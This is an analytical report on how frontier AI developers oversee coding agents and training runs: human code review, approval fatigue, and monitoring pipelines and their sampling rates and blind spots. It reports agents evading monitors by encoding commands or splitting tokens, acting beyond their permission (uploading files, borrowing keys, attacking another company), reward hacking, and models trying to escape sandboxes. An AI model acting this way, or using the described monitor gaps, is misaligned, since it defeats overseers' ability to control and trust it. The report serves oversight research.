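The pattern is starker for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study. (Among repositories active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.) For ordinary pull requests without detectable AI, the share reviewed by people stayed at about 80%.

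He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as review became thinner. The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% at the beginning, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But people only reverse a change if they notice something wrong with it. Even a stable rate means more failures in total when volume doubles, and reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. It is unclear from the data whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that the agents had introduced.

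### Habituation, or better agents?

Overload is one reason people review less carefully. Another is habituation, in which people pay less attention to something because they have seen it many times without consequence. A reviewer who has approved fifty harmless changes may not read the fifty-first closely. Approval fatigue is the related tendency to approve requests without checking them carefully because there are so many.

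*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the early and late reviews of 400 people in open-source projects, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The comparison covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 and was made separately for each person.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The rates are low because many reviews contain only comments and no verdict. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by reviewer experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. The comparison of halves is safer because it compares each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, whereas the busiest people may be overrepresented in the most experienced group. Comments on particular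 lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that they could trust the agents more. They may have been deliberating under a growing backlog, which would fit the rise in the median wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become habituated, which Yu and colleagues think fits best.

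Some of the study's evidence is weaker than it looks. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone. But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and people had not, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The drop in comments is also ambiguous, because people comment when they find a fault, and an equally careful reviewer would write fewer comments on better code.

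The best argument for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If approval had risen only because the agents had improved, new reviewers in July should have approved about as often as experienced ones. But each person's experience increases with the date, and the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating the two effects. Yu and colleagues have shown that reviewers changed their behaviour, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they haven't shown that the change was a mistake.

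A larger study of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found a trend that seems to run the other way. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. The paper presents this as the opposite of habituation, but both findings can be true, since more pull requests may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

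Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For oversight, counting the developer as the author seems better in most cases, since someone who wrote a misleading task description is badly placed to notice what it left out.

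The two main explanations can both be true. Suppose agents put a serious fault in 10 of every 100 changes and reviewers catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. The agents then improve, and only 5 of every 100 changes have a serious fault. The reviewers notice the improvement, review less carefully, and catch only 2. More faults now get through (3 instead of 2), even though the reviewers were right that the agents had improved.

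Several kinds of data would help to tell these cases apart:

- **Planted faults.** A company could slip known bugs into some changes, with a safeguard to stop them from merging, and count how many its reviewers find. A falling catch rate would be direct evidence of inattention, because the company controls how hard the bugs are to find.
- **Hidden authorship.** Reviewers could judge similar changes without knowing whether an agent or a person wrote them. Any remaining difference in approval would have to come from the code.
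- **Long-term defects.** Following each merged change for months, and recording every fault that someone traces back to it, would reveal more than counting reversals.
- **Model upgrades.** An upgrade changes the agent at a known moment, while the reviewers stay the same.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracks how many pull requests developers merge before and after an upgrade, how many merge within an hour, how many fail automatic tests and other checks, and how many are reverted within 30 days. If merges rose after an upgrade and failures fell, that would suggest the agent had improved. If merges rose but failures didn't change, reviewers might be approving code more readily. These measures can't settle the question, because an agent can get better at passing checks without getting better at the work.

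### Careful with code, careless with commands

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still be careless about approving the agents' actions while they work. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers most often approved access to the internet and other external tools this way (36%), and least often the reading of secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

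Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though they had suspected that heavy users simply hear about more incidents. Developers who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving actions without close review more often, for six of the seven types of action.

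Volunteers and paid online participants reported these habits themselves, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other poor responses. A quick approval isn't always careless, because there may be little point in studying each command if an agent runs in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable. However, the survey found no relationship between how much freedom developers gave their agents and how many safeguards they used, which makes this defence less convincing.

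Approving each step may not be the best use of a person's attention. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This could work well for an honest agent that sometimes misunderstands its task, but it offers much less protection against a single destructive command, which takes effect before anyone can interrupt.

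Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes, did go with more careful approval. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets. This may be because careful people do both, or because having something concrete to look at helps, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

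### How much of this applies to frontier developers?

None of these studies observed reviewers inside a frontier developer, and their findings don't all transfer equally well.

The finding about workload probably transfers best. It requires only that the volume of code grow faster than the supply of reviewers, a bottleneck Anthropic itself reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and most of them were presumably dealing with far fewer agents than a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI. The company in the study by He and colleagues also resembles a frontier developer in some relevant ways, since it encouraged experiments with AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

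The evidence on habituation is harder to apply to frontier developers. Open-source maintainers often review the work of strangers' agents in their spare time. An employee of a frontier developer should be more careful, because she depends on the systems being changed, knows the people involved and can ask them what they wanted. But she also sees many more changes from the same agent, and people stop looking when most changes are fine, as these probably are.

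Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers whose remarks suggest that people there read code less closely than they used to. Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. A researcher who posts as roon wrote that people now have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the output, although they still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks don't establish a company's practice, but they are more direct evidence about frontier development than any survey of freelancers.

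The reassuring results on code quality apply least well to frontier model development. Software companies learn about many faults from customer complaints, but a research team with a subtly wrong experiment gets a number that looks reasonable and has no one to report the fault. The quality measures are also all designed to catch honest mistakes. An agent that wanted to plant a hidden weakness would write a change that passed the tests, looked ordinary and never needed reversing, so a company with a serious problem of this kind could have excellent merge and revert rates.

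Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the team produced it, but they would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depended on that work until they had fixed the gap in their understanding. The audit would show whether the people who approved the work understood it, which counts of reviews or comments cannot show, but it would not find bugs by itself.

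### More scrutiny for riskier changes

If people can't read all the code carefully, they can still choose which parts to read. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already require extra human review for high-risk changes, and 65% want the agent to check with them before it alters critical, production or security-sensitive code.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) turns this into a procedure, using a bank as the example. The procedure assigns each task to one of three tiers based on whether regulators consider human oversight necessary for the function, how directly the code affects customers, how easily the bank could undo the change, and how sensitive the data are.

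| Tier | What people do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve deployment | Changing the threshold for approving credit |
| 2 | Approve deployment after the agent has written and tested the code | Updating the money-transfer screen in the mobile app |
| 3 | Step in only if monitoring finds something unusual | Adding a field to an internal log |

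Kang estimates, from a model of the process, that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of coding with agents. No bank has tested it. The classifier is meant to choose Tier 1 when a task's classification is uncertain, but the published rules check for direct contact with customers before they check for uncertainty, so an uncertain task that affects customers directly would end up in Tier 2.

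A frontier developer could not simply copy the bank's criteria, which treat internal code as relatively safe because mistakes in it don't reach customers directly. At a company that trains frontier models, some of the most dangerous changes are to the internal code that monitors agents, controls access to model weights, prepares training data and scores safety tests. Kang's rules would put many of these changes in Tier 3. Reversibility would also need a different definition, since reverting a change to the training code does not reverse the training already done with it.

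Risk grading also requires deciding when to relax review. Kang would let a type of task move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments if no anomalies had appeared, reviewers had rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and compliance staff agreed. An inattentive reviewer rejects almost nothing, so inattention would help a task qualify for less review. Kang recognizes that reviewers tire and suggests tracking how long they take and how often they modify the code.

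The same difficulty affects systems that adjust themselves. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to stop and ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals. In a small test, the agent was given the simulated history of a cautious developer and had to make 11 changes. An AI judge decided that 4 of them called for a check with the developer. Hedwig stopped for all 4, and for 2 others that didn't need it. Claude Code, given the same preferences in a written instruction file, stopped for only 2 of the 4 and made 2 changes that its instructions had told it to raise first.

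The result supports enforcing limits outside the model instead of trusting it to follow instructions, though the evidence is limited to 11 changes and an invented developer. Hedwig has some hard rules that approvals cannot loosen, and it also takes account of how carefully the developer reviews changes. For everything else, it becomes more permissive as approvals accumulate. A developer who approves changes without reading them would therefore lead it to stop asking for approval, unless someone occasionally planted a fault to check whether the developer was still paying attention.

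## How do developers monitor agents and training runs?

Code review covers only the work that someone submits. An agent can delete a colleague's jobs, copy a password or run a badly designed experiment without opening a pull request, and the researcher who started it may be asleep. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore record what their agents do and use other models to read the records. They do something similar during training, when they also need to know what the model is learning to do.

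### From a recorded session to a person

The published systems differ in detail but follow much the same steps. Suppose the agent that was fixing the slow training program can't open a directory. It searches an old script, finds a colleague's access key, and uses it to get in.

To monitor an agent, the company's software first has to save its trajectory, including the researcher's request, the agent's reasoning, and each command with its result. If the researcher ran the agent through a homemade tool that doesn't save the trajectory, the company has no record to monitor.

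A monitor then reads all or part of the trajectory. The command that used the key looks like an ordinary login, so the monitor can recognise the problem only if it also sees the earlier step where the agent found the key or the reasoning where it decided to use it.

The monitor assigns a category and a severity to whatever it finds. The system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If an agent used a borrowed key to open a directory, that would count as unauthorised access, and its severity might depend on what was in the directory.

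Most flags are false alarms, so the next step is to discard as many of those as possible. For example, a monitor might flag an agent for using a colleague's key when the colleague had told the researcher to use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers Mythos Preview, reports that one monitor flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic and a second stage discards about 95% of those flags. At these rates, a million exchanges would produce 10,000 flags, of which 500 would remain. Another tool condenses and ranks the remaining flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Anthropic's researchers read around 50 trajectories a week across all the company's offline monitoring of internal agents.

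People then decide how to respond. At Anthropic, someone reports the case on the internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. They might undo what the agent did, search the records for similar actions, or change how the company trains its next model. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. That is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but a rare failure may be the only early sign of a serious one.

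### Before or after the action

Offline monitoring examines actions after the agent has carried them out. Blocking monitoring can stop an action or a session before it goes further, but it costs more and makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

The advantage of blocking is speed. An agent that issues a command every 20 seconds will issue 90 in half an hour. A reviewer who opens an alert after 30 minutes may be able to undo all of them, or may find that one deleted the only copy of something. Anthropic calls offline monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. Publishing is often irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions that the company quickly closed a proposal that one of its models had posted publicly without permission, but other people had already read it and used the method.

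A blocking monitor responds quickly, but the agent has to wait for each check. If each check takes two seconds, a session of 500 commands takes about 17 minutes longer. The monitor also has to check every action, because it can't protect against the ones it skips. An offline monitor can read a sample, such as a quarter of the traffic, or wait until the computers are less busy.

False alarms are the bigger problem. A false alarm from an offline monitor takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but one from a blocking monitor stops an agent that was doing its job, perhaps for the whole night. Suppose a blocking monitor wrongly flags 1% of actions, independently of one another. In a session of 500 actions, it would raise about five false alarms, and fewer than one session in a hundred would finish without any. To interrupt no more than one session in twenty, the monitor could wrongly flag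 only one action in 10,000. The usual way to reach that rate is to flag only the most blatant cases, so a blocking monitor tends to miss things that an offline monitor would catch.

Anthropic also argues that late detection can still protect a company. Suppose a misaligned model gets *n* good opportunities to do harm and takes each one with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is largest when *p* = 1/*n*. For large *n*, that maximum is about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the model either never acts or acts at least twice, and repeated action gives the monitor more than one chance to notice.

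The 63% is less reassuring than it sounds, because in more than half of those cases the model never acts. Among the cases where it does something harmful, it acts just once about 58% of the time. But this assumes a model that has perfectly tuned its behaviour to act just once, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could not do that. The argument also applies only to damage that the company can repair after the first attempt.

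A company can combine the two approaches by letting each action run while a monitor follows the session and stops the session if a suspicious pattern emerges. This doesn't prevent the action that triggered the alarm, but it does prevent the ones that would have followed. OpenAI moved toward this approach during 2026.

### OpenAI's changes between March and August

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, read whole sessions, including what the agent saw, its chain of thought and its actions. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic this way, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. The company aimed to have a person review serious cases within 30 minutes.

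Over five months, the system read tens of millions of trajectories. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Its findings included agents that encoded commands to get them past a monitor and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI saw no sign that the agents had motives beyond finishing the task. The lack of highest-severity alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised such a case.

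Using the best available model as the monitor is risky because, if that model is scheming, it might overlook scheming by another copy of itself. One of the system's developers has said that OpenAI has several models, including older ones, read each trajectory. This should help if the older models are less likely to scheme, though they may also understand less of what a newer agent is doing.

The 99.9% figure also covered less than it might appear to. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had tools. A company can monitor nearly all its coding agents and still fail to monitor a model during an evaluation.

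The July change followed problems with a model that could work alone for very long periods. Among other things, the model had split an access token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. Controls that check one action at a time are badly suited to catching this, because neither piece looks like a token. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

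The user who makes this decision is easy to reach and knows what she asked for, so she can often clear a false alarm in seconds. But she also wants the task finished and may have clicked "continue" many times before without anything going wrong, so she could easily develop the habits that weaken code review. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. It says this has not weakened the safeguards, but gives no figures for how often the monitor stopped sessions before or after the tuning.

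The August system, which OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, gives the most serious decisions to other people. It works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step.
2. If a classifier picks up a possible concern, automated investigators examine the model's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. Each further investigator is more sophisticated and uses more computing power.
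3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring turns up concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

Unlike the March system, the internal classifiers give the company some evidence that doesn't depend on the model writing down its intentions. As a model works, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, from which it produces its text. A classifier can learn which patterns in these activations tend to accompany, say, an attempt to break into a system. Such classifiers usually need little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway.

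OpenAI checks sessions continuously with classifiers that need little compute, and saves its strongest model for the cases that seem to need it. Having the strongest model reread everything at each step would take far more compute. Suppose a session has 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each. Reading it once at the end means processing 100,000 tokens, while rereading the whole session so far after every step means processing about 5 million, or fifty times as many. Saving earlier computations would reduce the compute needed, but the amount would still be large.

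The rule in the final step shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. If the teams are still arguing about a flag after 30 minutes, it should lead to a pause. But the pause still depends on people acting. If the alert and the investigation each take their full 30 minutes, the agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detected something. An agent that can issue a command every few seconds could take many actions in that time, so this process is far from blocking them.

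OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, because it thought the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that the August system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used by the agents it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing that updates it during training.

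The 20% overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If the company monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10% of its total inference compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it now monitors. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

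Even so, 20% is a substantial overhead at a company whose researchers compete for chips. Unlike a safety team's salaries, it also grows with agent activity. A developer could reduce it by sampling less activity or using a weaker monitor, and the reduced oversight would not be visible until an incident exposed it.

### Anthropic's sampled monitoring

Anthropic's offline system relies much more on sampling. It has two kinds of monitor. The first kind reads only the agent's latest output, including its reasoning. The second kind also reads the prompt, which contains the request and usually much of what has happened so far. It also examines everything the first kind has flagged.

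rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, lists the sampling rates. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run commands and use tools.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
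| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These rates apply to single exchanges, and a long session contains many. If a coding session includes ten consequential tool calls, each with an independent 25% chance of selection, the fuller monitor has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of reading at least one. Because it also reads the prompt, it may receive most of the session from one call near the end. But if the harmful step comes last, the chance of sampling it is still only 25%. At the 0.2% rate, a session with 100 tool calls has about an 18% chance of having at least one selected. Flags from the output-only monitor would raise these chances.

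rud.is reports that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds pass through the fuller monitor at some point. The low rates elsewhere still matter, since the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

OpenAI's 99.9% is for coding traffic, which both companies watch most closely, while most of the low numbers in Anthropic's table are for other uses, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even for coding, though, OpenAI's monitor read whole sessions, while Anthropic's fuller monitor reads only some exchanges from them.

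Sampling can also miss problems when the evidence is spread across several sessions. Anthropic has had a similar problem with customers. According to rud.is, it caught several attacks through hijacked accounts only by looking at many requests over time. That requires keeping the earlier requests, and rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models.

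Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the end of August the company had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models, though it gives no new sampling rates. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls are needed because a monitor does not help if someone starts a session through the wrong tool.

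Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks actions during evaluations. Previously, the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The classifier looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task on every flag is tolerable in an evaluation because the company can rerun the test, but researchers would probably find it less acceptable in day-long coding sessions.

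In April, Anthropic described sandboxes and blocking classifiers for everyday agent work, but it had not tested either against the kinds of sabotage it was most worried about. By September, it said that a monitor checked every action on its most-used internal platform before the action ran. This covers much more than the offline sampling, but a quick check of one action can easily miss what a slower reading of the whole session would reveal, so Anthropic needs both kinds of review.

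This comparison leaves out Google and Meta because we lack details about what their monitors read, how many sessions they cover and who receives the alerts. Their absence is not evidence that they monitor less or have published nothing. Both companies took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's assessment of whether agents inside frontier developers could begin operating without permission, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of that work. They presumably let METR see something of their safeguards, but we can't infer these details from their participation.

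### Watching a model while it learns

During reinforcement learning, a model makes an enormous number of attempts at tasks. It can do damage directly during an attempt if it has tools and escapes its sandbox. It can also learn to cheat from an attempt if the task's scoring is flawed.

Anthropic checks the environments for scoring flaws before training begins. In April, it also ran a separate check for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic looked at whether a task rewarded the model for pursuing goals in the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment scored high on these criteria, and people who read through the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

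During training, monitors examine the model's attempts, and Anthropic uses the same tools to filter the examples that models learn to imitate. A separate system monitors internal agents, and in April it did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Anthropic logs all reinforcement learning attempts, so it can review them if it later learns what to look for.

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun, during training, to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments that had taught the model these habits, discarded three days of training, and resumed from a version saved before the habits appeared. Ideally, monitoring a training run catches problems this early, when going back means losing relatively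 little work.

By spring, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to rule on every environment that the automated review had flagged. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Each one had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

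To see how much these flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to score well. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. None of the company's publicly available models that took the same tests behaved as badly. Because the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, it doesn't show how much harm a few would do in a normal run, but it is a good reason to spend a month finding them.

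Monitoring a training run, unlike monitoring a finished agent, can teach the model to evade the monitor. If a developer lowers the model's score whenever the monitor catches it cheating, training rewards the model both for not cheating and for cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Over many attempts, the monitor could stop raising alarms even though the model cheats as much as before.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by not training directly against its monitors. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause and build a small, fixed test that reproduces it. They use that test to develop a fix, then train the model on data separate from both the test and the monitor. The original monitor can then serve as an independent check on the fix. In April, though, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of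 thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, and the company did not know how much difference this had made.

The same problem came up in August, when Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a real-time classifier for them. Anthropic modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it, but did not explain how. Most reinforcement learning then resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

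### The reading that people no longer do

OpenAI's March figures give a rough idea of how much human work a monitor can save. "Tens of millions" of trajectories means at least 20 million. If a person needed ten minutes to read each one, 20 million would take about 3.3 million hours, or around 4,000 people reading full-time for five months. Reading 1,000 alerts at the same pace would take about 170 hours, or one person working a day a week over the same period.

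Both estimates are simplistic. Nobody could properly read a several-hour agent session in ten minutes, so 3.3 million hours is probably too low. A serious alert would also take longer than ten minutes to investigate, and other people have to build and maintain the monitor. But even if each alert took two hours, investigating them all would take only 2,000 hours. No realistic change to the assumptions would make it practical for people to read everything.

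At these numbers, 19,999 of every 20,000 sessions produce no moderate alert. Unless people read some of these sessions for another reason, they see only the sessions the monitor flags, so the company can't distinguish a harmful session that the monitor misclassified from a harmless one.

Reading sessions at random helps developers find common problems, such as agents exaggerating their results, but it is a poor way to find rare ones, such as a single agent copying a password. Suppose staff read 1,000 random sessions, which would double their workload, and found nothing wrong. They could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all sessions had a problem that a reader would notice. With 20 million sessions, that could still leave almost 60,000 with such a problem.

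People choose what the monitor looks for, and a poor choice can hide incidents that it detects. The first-stage monitor flagged both incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster. The second stage filtered them out before they reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed it to focus on more dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer than necessary. At the end of August, it was still tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

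## How well does the monitoring work, and how is it tested?

OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts of the highest severity in five months, but that alone doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed their misbehaviour. The number of alerts depends on both how often agents misbehave and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor detects. Suppose one company's agents misbehave in 100 sessions a month and its monitor detects 90% of them, while another company's agents misbehave in 900 sessions a month and its monitor detects 10%. Both companies get 90 genuine alerts, but the first misses 10 bad sessions and the second misses 810.

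Trends in alerts are just as ambiguous. If alerts halve when a new model arrives, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or the monitor may be half as likely to catch it. To tell which, the company needs to know the monitor's detection rate, which it can measure only on sessions it already knows contain misbehavior. It can get these from employees' reports, records of past incidents, or transcripts constructed for the purpose.

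### Three sources of known cases

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. These sessions came from real work, so their realism is not in question. Missing one would have been clear proof of a gap in the monitoring.

A perfect score proves much less, because employees mostly notice the obvious cases. Suppose there are 200 bad sessions, half of them obvious and half subtle, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. Its true detection rate is 60%. If employees report 20 cases, all obvious, the monitor will still have caught every one. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes the same objection to OpenAI's result.

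OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, GovAI's term for invented transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. They count how many of these transcripts the monitor flags. The transcripts can show actions that no agent has yet taken, such as copying model weights out of the company, and the companies know in advance what the monitor should decide about each one.

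*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make such transcripts, which it used to study how models react to records of misbehaviour. The process starts from a scenario that specifies the environment, the user's task and the agent's harmful aim. One model writes the session, a second judges whether it looks real, and the process revises the transcript until it passes. The process also records where the misbehaviour occurs, so a tester could check whether a monitor flagged the transcript for the right reason.

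If a monitor flags 450 of 500 such transcripts, the sampling error on its 90% detection rate is less than three points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the 500 resemble what a misaligned agent would do. If they are all too blatant, the score will be too high, and generating another 5,000 the same way won't reveal the problem. The second model's approval shows only that the transcripts look realistic to that model.

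One way to make the test more realistic is to insert the harmful behaviour into a real session. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their organisation, Apollo Research, did this to test two automated systems that check agents' actions, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Another is to have a skilled person look for weaknesses. METR (2026) had a researcher spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and he found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims in its risk report. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned AI, later tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks and also found new weaknesses.

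The third kind of test replays records of past incidents through the company's current monitor. Anthropic applied the same idea to code review when it checked whether Claude would have caught the bugs behind old incidents on claude.ai. Replays are good for testing repairs, since a repaired monitor should flag incidents it previously missed. They can also show where the process failed. For example, a better first monitor would not have helped when Mythos Preview deleted jobs, because a later filter discarded the flags.

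A company can test a monitor by replaying past incidents, but only the ones it knows about. If the monitor found most of them in the first place, it will do well on them. Staff may also adjust the monitor until it catches every old incident without making it any better at catching new ones. They could guard against this by keeping some incidents out of development and using them only for the final test, though a company with six known incidents may not want to set three aside.

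Another kind of test gives a new model old tasks and counts how often the monitor flags its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This test uses the monitor to measure the model's behaviour, so it can't also show how good the monitor is.

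### From a flag to a response

A monitor can detect a bad session without anyone acting on it. If agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions and the monitor flags 90% of them, later filters might keep 80% of those 900, so that 720 reach a human reviewer. If reviewers escalate 90% of those, 648 remain. The company then acts on about 65% of the bad sessions, though it could accurately report that its monitor detects 90%.

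In this example, the monitor loses 100 bad sessions, the filters lose 180 and the reviewers lose 72. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 99% would bring the final figure to about 71%. If the filters kept every bad session, it would rise to 81%. A company that tested only the monitor would probably work on improving it, even though improving the filters could help more.

The filters have to limit what reaches human reviewers, because people could not read everything. According to Anthropic's August figures, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, or one in 2,000. If more than 50 of the flagged transcripts each week were serious, people working at that pace could not read them all, even with perfect filters.

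A company cannot safely test each stage on different transcripts and multiply the results, because a subtle case that the monitor barely flags may also be one that a filter discards and a tired reviewer dismisses. The most reliable method is to send the same constructed transcripts through the whole process and count how many lead to a response.

GovAI found that the companies had not published results like this. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag constructed transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts survive the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI had reported the comparison with its employees. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's offline monitoring was overall, and it knew of no other company that had published anything about its own. It recommends that companies do five things:

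1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. If the monitoring in the example covered only 80% of activity, and bad sessions were spread evenly, the final figure would fall from 65% to about 52%.
2. Report what fraction of constructed attacks reach human review. In the example this is 72%.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, which is 90% in the example.
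4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the constructed attacks similar to the attacks they might really face, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

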